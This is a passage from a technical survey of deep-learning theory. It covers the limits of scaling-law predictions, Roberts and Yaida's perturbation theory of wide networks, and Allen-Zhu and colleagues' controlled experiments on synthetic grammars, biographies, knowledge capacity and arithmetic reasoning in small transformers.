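Within these limits, the laws have passed tests of prediction. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fitted a power law plus a constant to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any of its results, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code. *Predict before you train* (2026) did the same for models of particle collisions. It predicted the losses of five new models, trained with up to 113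 times the compute of any model in the fit, to within 0.66%.

Such percentages can overstate a law's accuracy, because much of the total loss may be irreducible. For the best split of Gopher's compute budget, a 1% error in Hoffmann's total loss is an 8% error in the reducible part. Errors in the exponent also have a larger effect the further the law is extrapolated, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted reducible loss is off by about 2% after a tenfold extrapolation and 10% after a 10,000-fold one.

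A scaling law for the loss does not predict what a model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in ability. They also had no derivation of their formulas, and wrote that this made it hard to know when to trust the formulas. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still found no theory that reliably predicts the exponents from the data and the architecture.

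Kaplan and colleagues showed that their formulas must fail somewhere. Under their best split of compute between model size and data, the data grows so slowly that, at some budget, the formula for compute predicts a lower loss than the formula for data allows. They estimated that this happens at a loss of 1.7, with about 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, both uncertain by a factor of ten. The compute at that point is only about one and a half times what DeepMind used to train Gopher. Hoffmann's formula avoids this contradiction, but it also assumes that the best model size follows an exact power law. At their largest budgets, Hoffmann and colleagues saw the measured trend begin to bend toward smaller models.

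## Calculating network behaviour with perturbation theory

Roberts and Yaida, working with Boris Hanin, start from the definition of a network rather than from measurements of trained networks, as scaling laws do. They use the network's layers, random starting weights and learning rule to try to calculate what it will compute after training. They begin with the infinite-width limit, where the calculation is exact, and correct the result in powers of 1/n, where n is the width.

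### Why a simple theory might exist

Roberts (2021) argues in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* that short formulas can describe even a network with billions of adjustable weights, for the same reason that physics is possible.

There are 512 possible black-and-white images of nine pixels, and about 10^154 ways to sort them into two classes, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. If the labels had nothing to do with what the images showed, a learner could do no better than memorize them one by one. This is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all learning methods do equally well on average over every conceivable problem.

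Physical theories face the same difficulty. Suppose a magnet has 100 spins and every possible group of spins interacts with its own strength. Measuring all the strengths would take about as many experiments as anyone could ever perform on the magnet, so the theory would predict nothing. Restrictions that physicists observe in nature enormously reduce the number of strengths to measure.

| Which spins interact | Strengths to measure |
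|---|---|
| Any group | about 10^30 |
| Any pair | 4,950 |
| Neighbours on a square grid | about 200 |
| Neighbours, with the same strength everywhere | 1 |

Roberts calls this property sparsity: a theory has far fewer constants than the experiments it describes.

Roberts looks for sparsity in a neural network by describing how its outputs on different inputs vary together when the weights are random, rather than by listing the weights. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and someone who had the whole list could predict the model's answer only by running it. Roberts's description gets simpler as the network gets wider, even though the number of weights grows. For m inputs, it needs about 2^m numbers in general, only about m² at infinite width, and about m⁴ with the first correction in 1/n, where n is the width. For 100 inputs, these counts are roughly 10^30, 10,000 and 100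 million.

Roberts's argument gives a reason to expect that the calculation is feasible. It cannot explain why networks do well on photographs, because these counts are the same for photographs and for random noise. Roberts points out that large networks can memorize random labels.

### The infinite-width limit

Most of the book deals with multilayer perceptrons. A neuron in such a network adds up the signals from the layer before:

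z_i = b_i + Σ_j W_ij φ(z_j)

Here z_j is the sum that neuron j formed in the previous layer, and the activation function φ turns that sum into an outgoing signal. The W_ij are weights, and the bias b_i sets the threshold. Before training, each weight is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance C_W/n, and each bias is a draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance C_b. Dividing by n, the number of incoming signals, stops the sum from growing with n.

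In the first layer the incoming signals are the input itself, which does not change from draw to draw. A sum of fixed numbers with Gaussian weights is exactly Gaussian, whatever the width. In the second layer the incoming signals are random too. For any particular draw of the first layer, the second-layer sums still follow a Gaussian distribution, with variance

V = C_b + C_W × average of φ(z_j)² over the first-layer neurons

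V therefore varies between draws, but it contains an average over n independent neurons, so it varies less as n grows. In the infinite-width limit, V is the same for every draw, so the second layer is exactly Gaussian. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. Radford Neal described this limit in 1996 for networks with one hidden layer, and later researchers extended it to deeper ones.

A set of Gaussian variables with mean zero is fully specified by the average product of each pair. Roberts counts about m² such products for a neuron's responses to m inputs. The kernel, K, is the table of these average products.

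### What a finite width adds

At finite width V differs slightly between draws, and all the neurons in a layer share the same V. If one neuron's sum is unusually large, V is probably large as well, and the other neurons' sums are then likely to be large too. The connected four-point correlation measures this tendency. For two different neurons i and j it is

E[z_i² z_j²] − E[z_i²] × E[z_j²]

where E stands for the average over all draws. "Four-point" refers to the four factors of z in the first term, and "connected" to the subtraction of what the pairwise averages already explain. The difference equals the variance of V, which is of order 1/n.

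In particle theory, particles that don't interact have Gaussian statistics, and a connected four-point correlation appears when they can scatter off one another. A very wide network is therefore like a set of weakly interacting particles. In a network of width n, connected six-point correlations appear at order 1/n² and eight-point ones at order 1/n³. Roberts and Yaida note that physicists developed many of these tools for the strong nuclear force, where the number treated as large in the expansion is 3.

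### An exactly solvable case

A deep linear network shows how the correlation accumulates. Its activation function is the identity, φ(z) = z. In this example, the network has no biases and every layer has width n.

V is then C_W times the average of z_j², so each layer multiplies the mean square of the signals by C_W. After 100 layers, C_W = 1.1 makes the mean square about 14,000 times larger, and C_W = 0.9 shrinks it by a factor of about 38,000. The mean square stays the same only when C_W = 1, which Roberts and Yaida call the critical setting, by analogy with a magnet at its critical temperature.

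Now set C_W = 1 and let F stand for E[z_i² z_j²], again for two different neurons. In the next layer this quantity equals the average of V², where V = (1/n) Σ_j z_j². Squaring the sum gives n² products. Of these, n(n − 1) involve two different neurons, and each averages F. The other n are fourth powers of a single neuron's sum, and each averages 3F. Therefore

new F = [n(n − 1)F + 3nF]/n² = (1 + 2/n)F

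The first layer is exactly Gaussian, so F starts growing only at the second layer. By layer ℓ, it has grown by a factor of (1 + 2/n)^(ℓ−1), which first-order perturbation theory approximates as 1 + 2(ℓ − 1)/n.

| Width n | Depth ℓ | ℓ/n | Exact factor | First-order factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.018 | 1.018 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.195 | 1.180 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.219 | 1.198 |
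| 100 | 100 | 1 | 7.10 | 2.98 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 7.36 | 3.00 |

The error depends on ℓ/n much more than on n. A network of width 1,000 is close to the infinite-width limit with ten layers but far from it with a thousand. When n and ℓ grow together with the ratio r = ℓ/n fixed, the exact factor approaches e^(2r). Perturbation theory keeps only the first two terms, 1 + 2r, so it fails when r reaches 1.

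The depth-to-width ratio ℓ/n also controls how much networks differ from one random initialization to another. At criticality, the variance of the average squared signal in a layer is about 2ℓ/n times the square of its mean. For width 1,000 and depth 10, the standard deviation is about 14% of the mean. When ℓ/n is large, signals explode in some networks and vanish in others, so few are usable even with C_W set exactly to its critical value.

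Some predictions are inaccurate even when the ratio r is small. The average of z^(2m) grows by a factor of about e^(m(m−1)r), so the first-order formula becomes inaccurate at much smaller r for high powers, which depend on rare draws with very large signals. With r = 0.01, the factor for the twentieth power is 2.46, while the first-order formula gives 1.90.

### Criticality in nonlinear networks

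With a nonlinear activation function, the mean square K of a neuron's sum for a single input changes from layer to layer according to

new K = C_b + C_W g(K)

at infinite width. Here g(K) is the average of φ(z)² when z is Gaussian with variance K. A value K* that this formula leaves unchanged is a fixed point. Near it, each layer multiplies a small deviation in K by C_W g′(K*), which Roberts and Yaida call the parallel susceptibility.

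Networks must also keep different inputs distinguishable. For two similar inputs of equal size, each layer multiplies the squared distance between their signals by the perpendicular susceptibility, which is C_W times the average of φ′(z)². A deep network makes the two inputs indistinguishable if this factor is below 1 and magnifies tiny differences if it is above 1. Criticality requires both susceptibilities to equal 1.

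The most familiar example is the ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It halves the mean square, so g(K) = K/2. Its slope is 1 for half of the sums and 0 for the rest, so the average of φ′(z)² is also 1/2. Both conditions give C_W = 2, which keeps the mean square constant when C_b = 0. With C_W = 1, the mean square would fall to about a thousandth of its initial value after ten layers. Practitioners already knew C_W = 2 as Kaiming initialization, so here the theory explains an existing rule.

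### Depth as a renormalization flow

Roberts and Yaida interpret the step from one layer to the next as a renormalization group calculation. When a physicist replaces each block of nine spins with a single spin, the interactions between spins change strength. In a network, averaging over all possible values of one layer's signals leaves a distribution for the next layer alone. Each repetition changes the strengths of the correlations, and the last leaves only the distribution of the output. Roberts and Yaida call this "representation group flow", which has the same initials as renormalization group flow. The analogy is close, but a network's flow stops after a number of steps set by its depth.

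Physicists call an interaction relevant if it grows during the flow and irrelevant if it shrinks. The four-point correlation is relevant because at criticality it grows in proportion to depth. If it were irrelevant, networks would behave more like infinitely wide ones as they got deeper.

The flow also sorts activation functions into universality classes. One class contains tanh, an S-shaped curve that passes through the origin. Close to the origin tanh(z) is approximately z − z³/3, and the critical settings are C_W = 1 and C_b = 0. The formula for K becomes

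new K = K − 2K² + …

The solution at large depth is K ≈ 1/(2ℓ). For the sine function, the coefficient of K² is −1 instead of −2, so K ≈ 1/ℓ. Both functions give power laws with the same exponent but different coefficients, much as different fluids share the exponent β. The size of the input affects only terms smaller than the leading one.

| Class | Examples | Mean square of the signals at criticality |
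|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant | linear, ReLU | stays constant |
| K* = 0 | tanh, sine | falls as 1/ℓ |
| Half-stable | SWISH, GELU | approaches a nonzero value as a power of depth |

SWISH and GELU are smooth relatives of the ReLU. Some other functions have no critical setting. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, the conditions would require a bias variance of −4, which is impossible. Subtracting 1/2 from the sigmoid turns it into a rescaled tanh, which solves the problem. The softplus, another smooth version of the ReLU, cannot meet both conditions, even when shifted to pass through the origin. Roberts and Yaida advise against using either function in deep networks. They note that practitioners already tend to prefer the ReLU to the softplus, though this is only informal evidence for the theory.

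These classes describe networks with random weights. They give no reason to expect that trained networks share scaling exponents for the test loss.

### Replacing the algebra with diagrams

Calculating the four-point correlation for nonlinear networks takes many pages of integrals. *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* (Banta, Cai and colleagues, 2023) shortens the calculation with Feynman diagrams, the pictures particle physicists use to track terms in an expansion. The basic rule is that a pair of lines, representing two signals in one layer, attaches to a single neuron in the previous layer and contributes a factor of C_W/n.

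The four-point correlation has two such pairs, and at leading order only two diagrams contribute:

- **Both pairs attach to the same neuron.** There are n neurons to choose from and two factors of 1/n, so the total is of order 1/n. This is new correlation, which the layer itself creates.
- **The pairs attach to different neurons.** There are about n² choices, which cancel the two factors of 1/n. But different neurons are independent at infinite width, so the diagram contributes only through the four-point correlation that the earlier layer already had, which is itself of order 1/n. This is inherited correlation.

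In the deep linear network at criticality, each layer passes on the inherited part unchanged and adds a new part of about 2/n times the square of the mean square. This reproduces the linear growth with depth.

Diagrams with closed loops cause a difficulty because a loop sums over all n neurons in a layer, and the resulting factor of n can cancel the 1/n that should have kept the term small. In Roberts and Yaida's formulation, one avoids this by working with only a few neurons of a layer at a time, or by making each layer much wider than the one before. Banta and colleagues instead introduce extra variables called ghosts, a device from particle physics. Loops of ghosts have the opposite sign and cancel the unwanted terms. This cancellation reflects the fact that signals travel only forward, so a later layer cannot affect the statistics of an earlier one.

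The diagrams also show how adjusting only C_W and C_b can control a network's infinitely many correlations, any of which might otherwise grow exponentially with depth. Banta and colleagues find that the same piece of diagram determines how a small change in any correlation passes to the next layer. The piece appears once for the two-point correlation, twice for the four-point and three times for the six-point. If it transmits a small change unchanged in size, all the correlations follow power laws near the fixed point. They show that the usual critical settings achieve this, to leading order in 1/n, for the scale-invariant and K* = 0 classes. Earlier calculations had found the pattern only up to the eight-point correlation, and only for identical inputs.

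Their diagrams apply to networks before training. Banta and colleagues name the extension to training as the next step.

### How training changes the tangent kernel

Roberts and Yaida do treat training, by following how each update changes the network's output. Let f(x) be the output for input x, and let θ_p be the parameters. One small step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the output by approximately

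change in f(x) = −η Σ_x′ H(x, x′) e(x′)

The sum runs over the training inputs x′, and e(x′) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output at x′. For a loss of half the squared error, e is simply the output minus the target. The function H is the neural tangent kernel:

H(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p) × (∂f(x′)/∂θ_p)

The neural tangent kernel between inputs x and x′ is large when the same parameters strongly affect the outputs at both inputs in the same direction. Training on x′ then also changes the output at x.

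In Roberts and Yaida's infinite-width limit, the neural tangent kernel H is the same for every draw of the weights and stays constant during training. The output then obeys a solvable linear equation. This is lazy training, so the network learns no new features. The theory also predicts that the details of the learning algorithm have no effect on the trained network, which contradicts experience with real networks.

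At finite width, H changes during training. To calculate the effect, Roberts and Yaida expand the trained output in powers of the change in the parameters. At infinite width, only the starting output and its first derivatives matter. At order 1/n, second and third derivatives matter too. The second derivatives determine how fast H changes as the parameters move, and the third derivatives determine how that rate changes. Fourth and higher derivatives contribute only at order 1/n² or smaller. The problem therefore remains solvable, and its solution depends on the learning algorithm and includes feature learning.

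A network with one hidden layer and a single input, x = 1, makes the size of the effect visible. Let its output be

f = (1/√n) Σ_i u_i v_i

where the u_i are the weights into the hidden neurons and the v_i are the weights out of them. Taking the derivatives gives H = (1/n) Σ_i (u_i² + v_i²). When the steps are very small, f changes at a rate of −eH and H at a rate of −4ef/n, so the quantity

H² − 4f²/n

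stays constant throughout training. Suppose that H starts at 2, f starts at 0 and the target is 1. By the end of training H has risen to √(4 + 4/n), which is 2.10 for n = 10 and 2.01 for n = 100. At infinite width it remains at 2. The rise in H reflects a change in the hidden signals u_i, which have adapted to the target.

In deeper networks the change in H grows with depth, and the expansion parameter is again ℓ/n. Roberts and Yaida's most ambitious claim is that a useful network needs ℓ/n to be above zero to learn features, and well below 1 to keep the differences between random draws from overwhelming it. If they are right, perturbation theory is accurate for exactly the networks that work well. Residual connections, which let signals skip layers, extend the usable range to larger ratios.

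The book includes no experimental plots to support this. Roberts and Yaida say that they checked their formulas privately and that readers can easily do the same, so evidence about trained networks has to come from other work.

The claim also depends on the choice of scaling. If the output in the small example is (1/n) Σ_i u_i v_i, with a correspondingly larger learning rate, the constant quantity becomes the square of the average of u_i² + v_i², minus 4f². Training to the same target then raises that average from 2 to 2.83 at every width. The µP rules for carrying a learning rate from small networks to large ones use a scaling of this kind. A network scaled this way can learn features even in the infinite-width limit, where every correction in 1/n is zero.

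## Controlled experiments on synthetic text: the physics of language models

Roberts and Yaida's calculations describe a network in detail, but many of them give the same result whether the network will train on photographs or random noise. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and his co-authors concentrate on the data. In the series *Physics of Language Models*, they write programs that generate text, train a standard transformer on it, and measure what the transformer learns.

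### Why generate the text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) object to ordinary training text because nobody knows what it contains. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, they give the example of a model that correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born. The model may have extracted the answer from a biography of Lincoln, or it may have been trained on the same question and answer from somewhere on the internet. Deleting the question from the training text would not rule out the second explanation, because a paraphrase or a French translation might remain.

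Comparisons between models are just as hard to interpret. Llama-70B scored 63.6% on a test of world knowledge and Llama-7B scored 48.9%. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) doubt this means that a model with ten times as many parameters stores only 1.3 times as much knowledge.

To address this, they split a language model's ability into parts, such as grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, and generate text that exercises one part at a time. They train many small, randomly initialized models on this text and vary one factor at a time, such as the wording, the amount of data or the depth of the network. Most of the models are versions of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, with 12 layers of width 768 and about 100 million parameters.

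They also examine the trained networks with probes. To build a probe, they freeze the network and train a simple classifier, usually a nearly linear one, to predict some property of the text from the network's internal signals. If the classifier succeeds on the trained network but does much worse on an untrained one, then training has made that information easy to read from the signals.

"Physics" here refers to experimental method. The series aims to find "universal laws of all LLMs" (large language models), according to the abstract of an ICML tutorial on it, *Physics of Language Models*. The researchers reach these laws by generalizing from experiments, whereas Roberts and Yaida start from the equations of the network. Some of the laws contain a measured constant, and others only state what a model can or cannot learn from a certain kind of text. In a later part of the series, Allen-Zhu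 (2025) uses the approach to compare architectures.

### Grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on strings of digits from context-free grammars. A context-free grammar is a set of rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a short sequence of others. A tiny invented example has three symbols and two rules for each:

S → A B or B A

A → 1 2 or 2 1 1

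B → 1 2 1 or 2 2

Generation starts from S and applies a randomly chosen rule to each symbol until only digits remain. For example, S might become A B, then A becomes 1 2 and B becomes 1 2 1, giving 1 2 1 2 1. A reader who has seen only these five digits, from left to right, cannot yet tell where the first phrase ends. It is 1 2, from A, if the string stops there, but 1 2 1, from B, if another 1 follows to make 1 2 1 2 1 1.

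The grammars in the experiments have seven levels and produce strings of up to 729 digits. The hardest one allows more than 10^80 strings, but random guessing would practically never produce one because they are a tiny fraction of all strings of similar length. A grammar extracted from real English sentences was too easy, since a transformer with about 100,000 parameters could learn it.

The usual way to check a long string is dynamic programming, which finds the symbols that could have produced each short stretch, stores the answers, and combines them to cover longer stretches. In 1 2 1 2 1, the first two digits could come from A and the last three from B, so the whole string could come from S.

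After training on 4.9 billion digits of fresh text, the transformers usually produced valid strings, and they had not just memorized a few. For the hardest grammar, the variety of one model's output was an estimated 270 bits, close to the grammar's own 268. The original GPT-2 labels each token with its absolute position, and on the hardest grammar its predictions were about ten times further from the true probabilities than those of a version that uses the distances between tokens.

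The training text contains only digits, not the symbols that produced them. Even so, for the hardest grammar, a probe on the trained network identified the symbol above each digit with 93 to 100% accuracy, depending on the level. On an untrained network, the accuracy was 45 to 71%. The information about a phrase was concentrated around its last digit.

Allen-Zhu and Li also examined attention, the operation by which a transformer brings signals from earlier positions to the current one. Attention from the end of one phrase went disproportionately to the ends of adjacent phrases. Dynamic programming requires the same look-up. To conclude at the end of B that A followed by B forms an S, it must retrieve the result stored at the end of A.

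Allen-Zhu and Li take this as strong evidence that the transformers largely imitate dynamic programming. The measurements fit that account but do not identify a particular procedure, because there are exponentially many ways to carry out dynamic programming. A probe can also detect information that the network does not use. They ran each training experiment once to leave computing time for more grammars and settings, so the results do not show how much outcomes vary between runs.

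In the grammar experiments, training on flawed strings also helped models complete corrupted ones. Allen-Zhu and Li scrambled about 15% of the digits in the opening of a string and asked models to complete it. Models trained on perfect strings succeeded about 30% of the time. Adding errors to the training strings raised the success rate to 60–82%, depending on the kind of error, provided that the model chose only the most likely digits when completing the string.

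### Facts in one wording and in several

For Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and wrote a program to produce their biographies. Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's date and city of birth, university, major, employer and place of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

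They trained a model on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people. They then asked it the same kinds of questions about the other half. The model had seen facts about these people only in their biographies, so a correct answer had to come from there.

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
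| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person had memorized the text. Given the preceding words, it predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. But after fine-tuning, it answered hardly any questions correctly except those about birth dates, of which it got 33% right. A model with 682 million parameters did no better after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

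To find the cause of the failure, Allen-Zhu and Li used a probe to predict each person's employer from the network's signals at successive points in the biography. With one biography per person, accuracy stayed near 2% until just before the employer's name, then jumped to almost 100%. The network had tied the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university, and a question that mentions only the person's name doesn't supply that text. The birth date was a partial exception because it always came directly after the name. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probe could predict all six facts almost perfectly right after the name.

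The failure also depends on when questions enter the training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training text, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Rewording the biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, also improved answers about people whose biographies had only one wording. They recommend that developers rewrite important documents in several ways before training, because fine-tuning may be too late to fix the problem.

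Other researchers now use the same kind of biographies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses them partly because no fact in a biography follows from the others, so a correct answer shows recall rather than reasoning.

### Using a stored fact

A model may recall a fact and still be unable to use it. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) started from a model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies of each person. This model could learn to give birth dates and majors almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions that require one step beyond recall, such as whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, or which of two people had the major ranked higher in a fixed, arbitrary ordering of 100 majors.

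| Question | People used in fine-tuning | Guessing | Answering directly | Writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Is the birth month even? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose major ranks higher? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

There are only twelve months to classify, so 10,000 people should be far more than enough. The model did well when it first wrote out the month or the majors, but it still needed this step after being fine-tuned on examples that included it. When it answered questions about majors directly, it did barely better than guessing, even after 2.5 million training examples.

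Allen-Zhu and Li tested reverse look-up by asking for a person's name given the other facts. When the training biographies began with the name, accuracy was near zero, even if the question supplied all six facts and asked only for a first name. Accuracy rose only when some facts came before the name in the training biographies. GPT-4 had similar trouble in their 2023 tests, though they could not check what its training text contained.

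Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models cannot do reverse look-up unless the training text also states the facts in reverse. They attribute this to training that always predicts the next token from the ones before it. Their experiments support the conclusion for transformers of the kind they trained, including larger ones trained on up to 50 times as many biographies, but do not rule out that a different training method would succeed. They suggest adding reversed text to the training data or letting the model search a collection of documents.

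### Two bits per parameter

In Part 3.3, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge a network can hold. They counted it in bits, where one bit chooses between two equally likely possibilities. Choosing among 300 equally likely universities takes log₂ 300, or 8.23 bits. The program that writes the biographies draws the facts independently and with equal probabilities, so the total for one person is the sum of the bits for each fact.

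| Fact | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The place of work adds no information because the employer determines it. The program draws names from 160 million possibilities, and the model must learn which ones are in use. For a million people, this adds about log₂(160 million/1 million), or 7.3 bits per person. The total is then 54.9 bits per person, or 54.9 million bits for the whole dataset.

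If a model has learned only part of this, we use its loss to calculate how much it has stored. Suppose a model with 20 million parameters reproduces the names perfectly but has a total loss of 10 on each person's facts. The loss uses natural logarithms, so dividing it by ln 2 (0.693) gives 14.4 missing bits. The model stores 54.9 − 14.4 = 40.5 bits per person. For a million people, that makes 40.5 million bits, or 2.0 bits per parameter.

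This measure counts only the tokens that carry information, not stock phrases such as "was born on", whereas the test loss L averages over all tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that a network needs at least about this many bits of storage to reach a given loss on randomly generated facts, however it encodes them.

They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different wordings, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned a dataset almost perfectly whenever it required 1.8 bits per parameter or less. A model with about 30 million parameters should therefore be enough for the million people in the example. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

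Capacity thus grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The new finding is the coefficient. With 1,000 exposures, it stayed near 2 for networks of different depths and widths, for facts of different lengths and variety, and for the Llama and Mistral architectures. It stayed near 2 even without the transformer's MLP layers, the fully connected layers where many researchers had thought facts are stored. With 100 exposures, however, Llama and Mistral stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2.

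Storing each parameter with 8 bits instead of 16 after training did not reduce the capacity, so at 8 bits the networks were using about a quarter of the available space. Cutting the parameters to 4 bits each lowered the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li infer that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they believe exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. That comparison rests on a rough estimate of how much knowledge 20 billion words contain, and it assumes clean text and many repetitions. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text and the useful facts appeared 100 times each. The model stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the useless text. Putting a special marker in front of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two. A web address at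 the top of a page might serve the same purpose.

It is not settled whether 2 bits per parameter is a general limit. Morris and colleagues later distinguished memorization from generalization and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range.

### Arithmetic problems and planning

The facts in the biographies are independent of one another, so they cannot test multi-step reasoning. To test it, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote a program for Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* that generates school arithmetic problems. Each problem lists, in random order, how various quantities depend on one another, and the task is to calculate one of them. To keep the arithmetic easy, all calculations are modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

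One short problem is to find how many backpacks Central High has. There are two kinds of backpack, school daypacks and messenger backpacks. The solution is as follows.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| School daypacks in each dance studio | given | 17 |
| Messenger backpacks in each film studio | given | 13 |
| Film studios at Central High | 17 + 13 = 30 | 7 |
| School daypacks in each film studio | 12 + 13 + 7 = 32 | 9 |
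| Backpacks in each film studio | 9 + 13 | 22 |
| Backpacks at Central High | 7 × 22 = 154 | 16 |

The problem also describes another school, Riverview High, which doesn't affect the answer. The training solutions always leave out such unnecessary quantities. Because the program keeps the full calculation behind every problem, it can check each step of a model's solution as well as the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reuses the problems for this reason.

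Ye and colleagues trained one model on problems with up to 21 operations. The program can generate at least 90 trillion solution patterns at that length alone, and the tests used only patterns absent from training. The model solved over 99% of new problems with up to 21 operations and 84% of problems with 32. Memorized solutions can't explain the second result, since no training problem was that long.

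The model also almost never calculated anything unnecessary, which is hard to do without working out in advance what the answer requires. Ye and colleagues looked for this planning by applying a probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The probe identified which quantities the answer required with about 95 to 99.9% accuracy. When the question came last, another probe predicted which quantities depended on which before the question appeared, with about 99% accuracy. The training solutions never require the full set of these dependencies.

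The model's mistakes support this reading. When Ye and colleagues changed the question at the end of existing problems, the model calculated unnecessary quantities more often. The probe classified most of these quantities as necessary, so the error was usually present in the network's signals before the model wrote its first step. This links the signals to behaviour more closely than the grammar probes did, though Ye and colleagues did not alter the signals to see whether the solution would change.

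In the same experiment, a model with 16 layers of width 576 solved longer problems than one with 4 layers of width 1,920, although the wider model was twice as large. Ye and colleagues attribute this to planning, because before writing anything, the network must trace a chain of dependencies to determine whether a quantity matters, and longer chains require more layers.

Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape hardly affects its test loss on web text, and shape does not affect how many facts a model can store either. Ye and colleagues argue that a model's loss on internet text is a poor guide to how well it reasons. An average over all kinds of text could easily obscure a large difference on a few hard problems, which is the best argument for studying abilities separately.

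### Training on corrected mistakes

The most common mistake in these solutions is to start on a quantity before calculating everything it depends on. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* that a probe could often detect this mistake as soon as the model had named the quantity. They used the probe to send the model back to the end of its previous sentence to try again. On problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%.

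They then put mistakes into the training solutions. With a fixed probability, the program inserted a mistake before the correct step: the name of a quantity that the model could not yet calculate, followed by a marker meaning "go back". All models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their text trained on fewer problems.

| Probability of a mistake at each step | Correct on 23 operations | Correct on 32 operations |
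|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 87.2% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.4 | 90.6% | 94.8% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 93.9% |

(The two columns come from separate models, trained on up to 15 and up to 21 operations.)

A model can train on such text without learning to make many mistakes. When the probability of a mistake is 0.2, a model that favours likely continuations will usually write a correct step, because that is still the most likely continuation. Models trained on this text went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, compared with two to four times when the probability was 0.5.

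Timing mattered here, as it did with the biographies. A model trained on perfect solutions did not learn to recover from mistakes when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned it on corrected mistakes with LoRA, a common method that adjusts only a small number of parameters. Retraining all the parameters worked, but took as much computation as training on corrected mistakes from the start. Recovering from a mistake therefore seems to require a large change to the network, while detecting one requires only a small change. Ye and colleagues do not claim that their artificial problems are directly useful for building large models, and separate tests are needed to determine whether any of these results carry over to ordinary text.

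### A grammar simple enough to calculate with

Nothing in the series predicts from the rules of a grammar how much data a network will need to learn it. Grammars in general are too complicated for such a calculation, as *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) points out. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, made the calculation possible with a more regular grammar, the random hierarchy model. (Other researchers use simpler artificial data still, such as random walks on graphs.)

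Each string in the random hierarchy model belongs to one of c classes, and the network must learn to predict the string's class. The class label produces a group of s symbols, each of these produces a group of s symbols at the next level, and so on for h levels, so the finished string has s^h symbols. There are v different symbols at each level, and each label or symbol has m equally likely rules for producing a group. The experimenter draws the rules at random before generating any data, making sure that no two different symbols produce the same group.

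Groups that come from the same symbol are synonyms, because exchanging one for another never changes the class. A network that recognizes synonyms can replace each group with the symbol that produced it, leaving a shorter string with one fewer level, and then repeat the process. This is a form of coarse-graining, like replacing a block of nine spins with one. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep convolutional networks, a type often used for images, learn internal signals that stay nearly the same when one synonym replaces another.

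The network never sees the rules, so it has to find the synonyms from statistics. Because the rules are random, a given group appears more often in some classes than in others, and its synonyms show the same preferences. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated how many examples a network needs before these preferences stand out from chance. In outline, the argument compares two quantities:

- **The signal.** The relative difference in frequency between classes is about √(v/m^(h−1)). It shrinks at every level because each level mixes the effects of m rules.
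- **The noise.** Among t examples, a particular group appears at a particular place in a particular class about t/(cmv) times. Random counts vary by roughly their square root, so the relative error is √(cmv/t).

Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

t ≈ c × m^h

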